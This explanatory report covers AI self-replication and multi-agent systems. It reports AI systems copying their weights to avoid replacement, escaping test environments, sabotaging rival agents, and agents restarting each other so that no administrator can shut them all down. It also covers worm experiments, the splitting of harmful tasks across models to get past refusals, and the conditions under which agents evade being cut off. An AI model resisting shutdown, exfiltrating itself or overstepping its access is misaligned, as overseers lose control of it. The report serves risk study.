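A model that needs a data-centre GPU can spread to relatively few machines. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published research on whether smaller models could spread through cheap household devices instead. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments.

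The researchers first split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little for the whole model. Together, the boxes cost about $825 and could run the model slowly. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, a model with nine billion weights also ran on eight of the nine types of hardware Anthropic tried.

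The other experiment used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed a worm on one of them and instructed it to find the others, copy itself and start a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps separately but not the whole sequence.

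The small model on the television boxes did not spread by itself, but a larger model did. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has shown a model running on household devices and using them to infect more.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the target machines required no login. He also pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and that the agents had instructions to spread. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to demonstrate the headline claim.

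The missing login is the most serious of these problems. In the Toronto experiment, more attempts failed at gaining control than at any other stage, so a test that removes this obstacle can't show how far an agent would get. Anthropic chose household devices because their security is often poor, so a machine without a login is more realistic there than in a company's data centre. But many cheap devices do have a password, and the experiment did not test whether GLM-5.2 could get past one.

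The explicit instruction to spread matters less, because anyone who released such a worm on purpose would give it the same instruction. The test is still evidence of capability, but it provides no evidence that a model would try to spread without being told to.

Kurtzer is right that the experiments did not show a small model replicating from start to finish, and that part of Anthropic's claim is a forecast. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Anthropic expected small models that also carry their own weights to follow soon after. At the earlier stage, therefore, it seems a model could direct its copies from a separate machine, which would give defenders one important machine to find and switch off.

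No one appears to have reported a small model that meets the forecast yet, but small models are improving. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size produced four in 31. These few successes against easy targets still fall far short of reliable spread across many kinds of devices.

Anthropic also found that copies could improve without changes to their weights. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. Notes are a simple way for copies with identical weights to differ, and the selection described in *The AI Risk Spectrum* requires such differences.

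### When copies multiply faster than people remove them

Suppose each copy makes m attempts to create another before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. Each copy then leaves mp successors on average, and N initial copies lead to an expected N(mp)ᵍ copies after g generations. This number grows only if mp is greater than 1, so each copy must make more than 1/p attempts.

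| Experiment | p | Fewest attempts per copy for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm, full attack | 0.37 | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one working copy | 0.33 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, copy and next attack | 0.06 | 17 |

An estimate of 0.06 fits the formula better than 0.33, because only a copy that goes on to attack can contribute to growth. But 0.06 comes from only two successes in 32 runs, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.20. Growth could therefore require as few as five attempts per copy or more than 50.

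Passing the threshold does not guarantee that an outbreak lasts. With p at one in three and m at 4, each copy leaves 1.33 successors on average, so the expected number of copies grows about 18-fold over ten generations. But the first copy has a 20 percent chance of failing in all four attempts, and its line eventually dies out about 43 percent of the time. This would be a small obstacle to an operator who could start again, since five separate lines would all die out less than 2 percent of the time.

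The laboratory values of p all come from machines that researchers had made vulnerable. Most machines on the internet would not be suitable targets. If one in 1,000 had both a usable weakness and enough memory for the model, a success rate of 0.33 would fall to 0.00033, and a copy would have to try more than 3,000 machines on average. At half an hour each, that would take over two months. A quick scan could rule out many unsuitable machines in seconds, but scanning thousands of machines would make it more likely that someone notices.

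Defences such as firewalls and repaired flaws lower p, while monitoring lowers m because people remove copies sooner. Because all the copies run the same model, a defence that stops one will often stop many others. The formula also leaves out the supply of targets, which shrinks as a worm spreads. In the Toronto experiment, the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off, even though nobody was removing copies.

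On neglected machines, m could be very large. A copy that made one attempt an hour and went unnoticed for ten days would make 240 attempts, enough for growth even if only one in 200 succeeded. Anthropic expected the number of infected household devices to double every few days. If the number doubled every three days without interference, people would have to remove about 21 percent of the copies each day to keep it steady. A company might manage that on its own servers, but few people check what software their television box is running, so the work on household devices would fall mainly to manufacturers and internet providers.

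An outbreak can also be a problem without growing. If mp is slightly below 1, the number of copies falls over time, but a few might survive for months on machines that nobody inspects, and somebody could keep releasing new ones.

### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

In nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the agent to replicate. There is much less evidence about whether models would do so on their own. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* includes a scenario in which an agent working on an unrelated task discovers that people plan to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself to another machine without being told to. But the researchers had put information about the shutdown where the agent would find it, and surviving helped the agent achieve its long-term goal.

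Air and colleagues review several other studies of this kind. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues gave agents access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software for starting and stopping programs across them. More than half of the models tried to replicate when put under operational pressure. This is weaker evidence of a wish to escape than it sounds, because people use such clusters to run more copies of a program when they need them.

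Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when they learned they would be replaced. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to get its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. Because a model can show this behaviour often in one situation and almost never in another, a low rate in ordinary tests is only partly reassuring.

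Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations from 2023 to 2025. Over that period, the models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 percent. The many refusals in Air and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that current models tend to avoid replicating themselves.

How much a model's own inclination matters depends on the route. A model that publishes its own weights, as in Goedecke's scenario, has to attempt the escape without being told to. An abandoned agent needs only an initial instruction from a person. In the four-machine chain, each copy of Qwen3.6-27B passed the original prompt to the next, so every later copy followed an instruction that a person had given once, on a machine in Canada.

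## Arguments and experiments on composite systems

The agent that spread from Canada to India was a small composite system, made up of a language model and an ordinary program that carried out the model's commands. Neither part could have spread alone. Developers and regulators mostly judge one model at a time, so they need to know how far a system's abilities can exceed those of the models inside it. A better harness can extend what a single model can do, several models can divide a task, and large groups of agents can produce results that nobody planned. The evidence is strongest for harnesses and weakest for large groups.

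### What a better harness adds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, gave the non-public games to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in two harnesses. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in the other.

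The Standard harness treats every company's models alike. The model keeps only the notes it has written between moves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. The model's weights were the same in both harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (approx.) | Provider Adapter cost (approx.) |
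|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

In the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from none to the maximum added 27.5 points. Changing the harness while leaving the effort at none added 61.5 points and cut the cost by more than half.

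OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With its reasoning kept and the record condensed, the model scored 38.3 percent and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but ARC Prize's later result with Astra supports the finding.

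Much of this gain comes from letting the model use abilities it already had, since a person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly. A better harness cannot supply skills that a model lacks altogether. Still, anyone who tests a model in a poor harness before release will underestimate what other people can do with it later. The simulated network attack in which GLM-5.2 stalled may be an example. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also keep all its reasoning without asking any company for access, although the model may gain less if its developer did not train it to work that way.

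A capable model can also build part of its own harness. In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. Testers cannot inspect such tools before release, because they do not exist until the model writes them during a task.

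An outsider can get a large gain by combining other companies' models. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. It was designed for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver sees a few examples of a grid changing and has to apply the same change to a new grid. The system produced up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle, using text, images and code. A judging model then read all the reasoning together three times, each time giving two points to its first choice and one to its second. The two highest-scoring answers became the system's two permitted guesses.

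It solved 72.9 percent of the non-public puzzles, while the best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2 percent. ARC Prize ran the evaluation itself, though the preprint has not been peer reviewed. At $38.99 a puzzle, the 120 puzzles cost about $4,700. Some of the lead may come from making so many attempts. But on the public puzzles, the judges got seven more right than a majority vote among the same candidates would have, so the method of choosing also helped.

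Land also reports a puzzle on which all 29 candidates failed. A judge cannot help in such cases, because it can only choose among answers that the models have proposed. The system also relied on closed frontier models, so its success does not show that people can eliminate the open-weight lag by combining weaker models.

### Dividing a task between models

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested what happens when one person uses both a strong model trained to refuse harmful requests and a weak open model. The open model's safeguards can be removed, which seems acceptable if it is too weak to do much harm alone. Many harmful tasks include difficult steps that are harmless in themselves. The strong model can do these without receiving an objectionable request, and the weak model can do the easier, harmful steps.

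The strong models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3. The weak ones were five open language models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The four kinds of task were writing programs with a deliberate security flaw, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images, and writing tweets that would turn simulated users against a politician. The researchers also had each language model try every part of a task itself, to check that any gain came from combining models and not just from splitting the work. For each model working alone, the table gives the better of its two results.

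| Task and models | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs: Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed programs: Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings: Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

These gains are larger than two independent attempts would produce. If Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus had each tried the hacking scripts independently, at least one would have succeeded about 12 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for the combination. For Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus, at least one would have succeeded about 3 percent of the time.

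The weak model still has to be good enough for its part of the task. When Llama 2 13B replaced the 70B version, the combination produced flawed programs only 4 percent of the time. On most tasks, success rose when either model improved. For the tweets, combining models improved results by 5 points when the target was one simulated user and by 33 points when the same tweets had to work on two.

Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the programs and a language model to generate the tasks. Real attackers and security experts might have obtained different rates. Ordinary judging errors could not easily explain the jump from about 3 to 43 percent, but the smaller gains are less certain.

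Jones and colleagues published the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. The models it tested were old by then, and today's open models are much stronger than Llama 2. Later studies support the main finding, though they did not repeat the experiment exactly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested newer models and found that the gain came from the stronger model's answers, since splitting a task made results worse when that model would have answered directly. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), seven agents completed harmful tasks more often when the tasks were split into a series of innocent-looking parts than when they were given whole.

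Attackers have also used this weakness outside experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking jobs for separate Claude agents. Anthropic disclosed the case in November 2025.

### Why safe parts do not make a safe whole

The result follows from what "safe" means for each model. Let r(o) be 1 if an output o is harmful and 0 otherwise. A strong model s that always refuses harmful requests has r(s(x)) = 0 for every request x. A weak model w has r(w(x)) = 0 only for requests that an unskilled person could write. If that person's request x includes the strong model's answer to another request y, the weak model produces w(x, s(y)). The person could not have written this combined request alone, so the condition on w does not cover it, and r(w(x, s(y))) may be 1 even though both models meet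 the definition of safety that their developers tested.

Aligning the strong model better would not solve this, because the model already does everything its developer wants. The developer could make it refuse innocent requests, which would annoy many honest users, or try to detect the wider purpose of a series of requests. Detection becomes much harder when the requests go to different companies.

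Testing combinations in advance is also only a partial solution. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each combination can use different tools and divide the work in different ways. Every new release adds combinations with older models, so a model that was safe when released may later become part of a dangerous system without any change to its weights.

Jones and colleagues studied misuse, but their argument also applies to autonomous agents. An abandoned agent running on a small open-weight model could send hard problems to a hosted frontier model and handle the suspicious steps locally. The laboratory hosting the frontier model would then be helping the agent to run, even though the laboratory's containment was intact. In Palisade's replication tests, closed models relied on open ones instead, with Claude and GPT models installing open Qwen weights.

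Control, like safety, can hold for each agent but fail for the group. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites research showing that agents which each accept correction can resist it as a group. Suppose three agents all stop when an administrator tells them to, but each restarts any partner that has been silent for a minute. If the administrator takes more than a minute to stop each agent, they will never all be stopped. Every agent has obeyed the administrator, and testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

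### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research is based on the expectation that AGI will arrive as one model from one developer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it may instead first appear across a network of narrower agents, which they call a patchwork AGI.

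The argument starts from the uneven abilities of current models, which can solve difficult scientific problems but fail at trivial tasks. Different tools and harnesses make agents more specialised. Frontier models cost too much for many jobs, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough for a particular purpose. Shared communication standards then allow these agents to find one another and pass work along. Eventually the network might be able to handle any task, even though no single agent in it could.

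For example, several agents can work together on a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second to collect news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses the trends. The coordinating agent then writes the summary. Together they can produce a report that none of them could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better coordinating agent. It might even happen without a coordinator, through agents hiring one another. People could also do physical or specialised jobs while the agents set the objectives. In any of these cases, no developer would have decided to build the general system or tested it as a whole, and it would be difficult to say who was responsible for what it did. Tomašev and colleagues therefore worry more about networks that form spontaneously than about designed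 modular systems, whose builders could at least include safeguards. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) makes a similar distinction between planned and emergent agent markets, and treats an unplanned market with open links to the human economy as the default.

The argument gives good reasons to expect many specialised agents, but weaker reasons to expect them to become generally capable together. The financial report comes from a small team with a coordinator and a clear plan, which is very different from an open network that can do anything. Each transfer of work can also introduce errors. If each agent in a chain is right 95 percent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a chain of five succeeds 77 percent of the time and a chain of twenty only 36 percent. Single models are also becoming more general, so one may reach AGI before any network does. Tomašev and colleagues say they are describing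 a future network, not the agents in use today.

### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments on how groups of current agents behave. In the first, 45 agents searched for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all had the same instructions and could use a shared forum. They checked one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were genuine and new.

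The group of agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Independent agents using the same model, each searching its own section of code, found 21 in 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But the independent agents had to search within the core code, and roughly half of the group's discoveries lay outside it. Within the core code, the group found about five flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable to the independent agents' three. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so they differed mainly in where they looked. Some agents in the group built tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, much as the patchwork hypothesis predicts.

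Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to make a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were poor, whatever the team's size, even when the researchers assigned roles or put one agent in charge. Teams of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them. Teams of Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

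Yet a team of agents can build something substantial. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. They used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing to produce 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. The task may have suited agents better than the game did because it is easier to test whether a compiler builds Linux than whether a game is fun.

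Adding agents can also make the result worse. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as which person to hire. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups running other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

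Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. When agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs, one group sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In a market simulation, three to eight competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

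In the experiment that came closest to loss of control, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model contradictory instructions. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials for each model it tested. The agents soon assumed someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own software as somebody else's. Anthropic describes some of what they wrote as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

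The outcome of these conflicts depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of trials ended in a truce, often after the agents had cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in. In most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked out the others or the conflict did not end. More capable models were not always gentler, since some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

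Nobody had told the agents to sabotage anything, so the experiment is better evidence about propensity than most replication tests. Anthropic had also seen similar behaviour in real use, which prompted the experiment. But the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents extensive powers over the machines, and every agent was a version of Claude. The agents fought each other, which does not show that they would resist a person who tried to stop them. However, a program that keeps restarting itself to survive a rival would also make a human administrator's work harder.

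These results give the patchwork hypothesis mixed support. Groups of agents can specialise and find things that separate agents miss, but many struggle to share information or combine their work. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports that experiments with agent teams have found quite a few flaws. Poor teamwork would delay the development of a capable network, but a badly coordinated network might still be hard to stop.

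### The case for building systems from parts

Some researchers think composite systems are one of the best ways to keep powerful AI under control. Drexler, at the University of Oxford, contrasts a single agent that forms and carries out its own plans with what he calls an open agency. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and people decide what to pursue. Separate agents then carry out limited steps with fixed budgets and deadlines, while others monitor the results. He has in mind large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, for which human organisations already separate planning, work and auditing.

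The separation makes plans visible, because a plan that passes from one component to another has to be written in a form the next component can use, and people can often read it too. A plan inside a single agent may stay hidden. Evaluators can reject any plan that is badly explained. The model that drafts a plan cannot carry it out, and agents that carry out individual steps have no reason to pursue anything further. People can change the goal by changing the prompt, without resistance from an agent defending its old goal.

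An open agency can also tolerate imperfect alignment, because several components can catch each mistake. Suppose one plan in 100 is harmful, and three critics each miss a harmful plan one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one plan in 100,000 will be harmful and get past all three. A single agent that produced harmful plans at the same rate and had no critic would act on one harmful plan in every 100 plans.

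The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a related proposal in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would combine AI models with traditional software so that the whole is general and highly capable but none of its parts comes close to AGI. People would make the important decisions. Wherever the system acted on its own, its builders would have to state the probability of a failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do for other dangerous technology. Aguirre hopes that some properties, such as a working off switch, can be proved mathematically. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he expects AI to make such proofs possible for much larger ones.

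Even Tomašev and colleagues accept part of this case. They say a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could set rules for visible transactions between agents instead of trying to align a process hidden inside one model.

Anthropic's results reveal a weakness in this approach. If the three critics in the example above were copies of one model and missed the same plans, harmful plans would get through once in every 1,000, a hundred times as often. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics, and Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models. But a builder in a hurry may well buy three copies of the best model because that is simpler.

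Keeping AI systems legible may also reduce their performance. Astra got its best scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that preserved reasoning ARC Prize could not see. It wrote its visible notes in a compressed shorthand it had made up for the games. Aguirre acknowledges that AI components could communicate more efficiently in ways people do not understand, but says human understanding should take priority. A company competing on speed and cost would have reasons to prioritize efficiency instead.

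### Who assembles, inspects and halts the system

Drexler and Aguirre describe systems designed by responsible people, while Tomašev and colleagues fear a system that forms without a designer. Both accounts can be right. The number of parts matters less than who assembles them, whether anyone can inspect how they interact, and whether anyone can stop them all.

| System | Who assembles it | Who can inspect it | Who can halt it |
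|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency | An accountable institution | Its staff, through written plans and records | The institution |
| Puzzle solver built by Land | One researcher | The researcher, but not inside the closed models | The researcher, or the companies that supply the models |
| Open-weight agent that consults a hosted model | Whoever runs the agent | That person; the hosting company sees only its own part | That person; the company can withdraw its model |
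| Patchwork network | Nobody in particular | Each owner sees only some agents | Perhaps nobody |

Building an AI system from separate components helps people keep control of it only if they want to. A careful institution could build an open agency from released weights, but someone who wants an agent to run without interference could keep the planning and acting components and leave out the critics. Aguirre calls for strong restrictions on open releases of powerful models because users can probably remove the safeguards. Drexler also says that the world would still have to deal with dangerous agents that other people build, which would take a degree of coordination that may be hard to achieve.

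Safeguards also cost money, because critics and monitors use computing power, and they slow a system down. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safer agents could lose customers to cheaper ones that skip the checks. Each safeguard would also make an abandoned agent that pays its own server bill less likely to keep running, so the agents that lasted longest would tend to have the fewest safeguards.

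Whether composition makes a system easier to stop depends on how replaceable its parts are. Suppose a system uses three suppliers, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing it and cutting it off. If the system needs all three, the chance that it stops is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If it can run with any one of them, all three must cut it off, and the chance falls to 12.5 percent. In the Toronto experiment, switching off the shared pool of GPUs would have left most of the worm's agents with no model to run. Open-weight models offered by many hosting companies are closer to the second case, because an agent can move from one company to another.

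Stopping a large network also requires a record of who delegated what. Tomašev and colleagues argue that overseers would have to track every task an agent had passed to others, because those tasks might continue after the agent stopped. A company can keep such a record for its own product mostly through good engineering, but no one has the authority to demand one across many companies, rented servers and private computers.

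### What would count as evidence

Showing that an uncontrolled composite system exists would require evidence that the whole can do something important that its parts cannot do separately. A fair test would give the group and its best member the same total computing power, because many agents working side by side will usually achieve more than one agent with little computing power. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) offers a framework from information theory for deciding whether agents are working as a team or just running in parallel.

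The investigator would also have to show that nobody can reliably stop the system. The best evidence would be a record of failed attempts by those who should have been able to stop it, such as the operator, hosting companies and model suppliers. Unusual coordination would not be enough. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated without permission, but they did so during an evaluation that OpenAI was running.

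No publicly documented system appears to meet both conditions. Land's solver outperformed any single model on its test, but its builder could switch it off at any time. The Toronto worm ran on an isolated network, Anthropic's fighting agents ran on the company's own virtual machines, and human hackers directed the espionage campaign of 2025.

This absence is less reassuring because no one is in a position to notice such a system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems beyond any member's ability, and for clusters that keep exchanging large amounts of information. They also warn that a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Their monitoring plan assumes a controlled market where every agent has a registered identity and a legal owner, and tamper-proof logs record its actions. An agent running open weights on a server rented under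 a false name would appear in those records only if it joined the market.

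## What has been observed in systems already in use

Experiments can show that an agent is able to copy itself to a machine that researchers have left open to attack, but not whether people start such agents in practice, whether the agents cover their costs, or how quickly somebody notices them. Systems in use can provide evidence on those questions, though the evidence is patchy and some of it is false.

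Many cases probably go unreported. Anthropic at first overlooked one even though it had complete transcripts of its tests. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, after a configuration error left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. In August it realised that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Nobody keeps a comparable collection of transcripts for downloaded models, so most known cases come from companies that could review what their models had done.

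False and exaggerated reports lead people to overestimate what AI agents have done. People can pose as agents online, or tell an agent what to post, and readers usually can't distinguish these posts from ones an agent wrote on its own. Early in 2026, a project called Moltbunker offered agents a way to run and copy themselves on a network with no central operator. *Personality Self-Replicators* concludes that it was probably a cryptocurrency scam. Accounts of real research can also mislead. Clark introduced the Toronto worm with the words "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here", but its makers call it a prototype (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*).

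### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA large language model to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Within a week, somebody had posted a torrent of the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download files from one another, so no single company can stop the copying by deleting the files.

Dickson's *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* describes this leak but calls the model Llama 2. Llama 2 was the leaked model's successor, and Meta released it to the public in July 2023, so it belongs to a different route, authorised release.

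The leak shows how easily limited sharing can fail. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent. Selecting recipients carefully lowers the risk for each person, but one leak is enough to defeat the restriction.

The 2023 leak of LLaMA's weights provides little evidence about uncontrolled agents. LLaMA could continue a piece of text, but it came without the software that would let it act as an agent, and the models of 2023 were poor at long tasks. There is no well-documented case of anyone turning the leaked weights into an agent that nobody could stop. A leaked current frontier model would be far more capable, but it would also need far more hardware to run.

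### From ChaosGPT to OpenClaw

ChaosGPT, an AI agent from April 2023, had instructions to destroy humanity. It ran on Auto-GPT, an open-source harness that sent its requests to OpenAI's models. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter. It was never uncontrolled, because the developer could close the program at any time and OpenAI could close the account.

In 2026 persistent agents became an ordinary product. OpenClaw is free software that connects a language model to memory, tools, messaging channels and a scheduler. The scheduler lets an agent start work at set times without waiting for a person. OpenClaw attracted a lot of interest in late January, and by March it was the most popular software project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

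Several parties can stop a typical OpenClaw agent. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a research group that ran its agents on virtual machines rented from Fly.io, a hosting company. The group or Fly.io could shut down the machines, and any company supplying a hosted model could refuse the agents' requests.

*Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents carried out from 2 to 22 February 2026, presents 16 cases and classes eight as harmful. A separate audit, quoted in *Personality Self-Replicators*, tested an OpenClaw agent on 34 cases. The agent was generally consistent on tests of reliability, but it often failed when instructions were vague or open-ended, and small misunderstandings could grow into damaging actions. In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, attackers planted malicious packages among the "skills" that users share to extend their agents.

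These agents had owners who could, in principle, step in. An abandoned agent would have the same faults and nobody to correct them. Owners might also struggle to understand their agents, because OpenClaw's code and documentation ran to 4.7 million words. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes it as doubtful that any human knows all of it.

Moltbook, a social network meant for such agents, attracted more alarm than OpenClaw. Agents appeared to discuss their situation and make plans together. But outsiders could not tell which posts came from people, which from agents following detailed instructions, and which were roughly spontaneous, so the posts are poor evidence about what agents do when left alone. Moltbook lost nearly all its momentum within weeks.

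Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, focused on what a site like Moltbook could become. He described it as a giant shared scratchpad that agents might use to influence newcomers or coordinate on a large scale. He also asked how people's ability to control such agents would change once open-weight models were good enough to run them.

### Copying the personality instead of the weights

According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another amount to about 50 kilobytes of text. Even with its history and notes, an agent might need to copy only a megabyte, which takes about a second on a slow home connection. A large model's weights are about a million times larger.

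The post gives a harmless example. A woman tells her agent to make a copy of itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her account with a cloud company to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw, copies its personality files and starts the new agent. Both agents now have the same instructions and use the same kind of model. None of these steps requires a break-in, and several hosting companies offer small servers for free.

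The danger begins when the woman stops paying attention, or when the copy runs somewhere she cannot reach. Hosting companies, model providers and payment companies could still cut it off, and security researchers might find a flaw in the framework that disables many agents at once. An agent could get around these measures by hiding its server, switching to another model, moving to a new cryptocurrency or installing a repaired version of the framework. According to the post, shutting down an agent would range from simple to very difficult, with agents that use an open-weight model and a decentralised host among the hardest.

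The post also predicts that selection will favour agents that spread well, since editing a text file is enough to make copies differ. The effect of this selection depends on how often a change helps and whether the agents survive long enough to make more copies. Most lineages in nature die out, and the post acknowledges that these might too.

In the comments on the post, one commenter wrote that they had probably been wrong to think such agents could spiral out of control within weeks or months. The commenter said the agents had not been autonomous enough, but that the remaining gap did not look wide. The post's author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 percent, excluding scams that people start themselves. The main reason was that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks, so such agents depended on a few companies that could cut them off.

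That reason is weaker now that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has completed Anthropic's whole replication sequence. Many companies can host such a model, so no small group of them could cut off every agent that uses it.

A persona, a character that a model takes on in response to a prompt, can spread with even less infrastructure. Some personas have spread by persuading users to pass on the text that produces them. *Persona self replication experiment* describes an attempt to make a persona direct its own copying into other models. The original had trouble telling a copy from itself. The method also worked on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, so a persona that began on a hosted model may survive after the company withdraws that model. But a persona without a harness can only talk, and one that relies on users to spread it stops spreading when they lose interest.

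### Agents that pay for themselves

An agent that depends on its owner's credit card stops running if the card stops working. Several projects in 2026 tried to remove this limit by having agents earn their own money. The agents traded on prediction markets, took small freelance jobs, applied for regular jobs and launched cryptocurrency tokens. One project, Automaton, aimed to create self-replicating agents and release them.

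*Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many of these efforts failed and some succeeded, but the successes are hard to verify. Some people who claimed OpenClaw could make money were selling guides on how to do it. Convincing evidence would include financial records showing that the agent's income covered its server and model costs for months, without its owner adding money or finding the customers. No such records appear to be public.

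Agents' attempts to get resources during company tests are better documented. In one incident Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but failed to get the money and found a free email service instead. Live Science reports that an experimental agent built by researchers linked to Alibaba got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

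Neither agent supported itself, because the companies running the tests paid for the computing. The cases do show that agents sometimes look for money or computing power as a step in another task, without being told to. The Mythos case also suggests that a lack of money may not stop an agent, since many useful services are free.

### Malware that calls a language model

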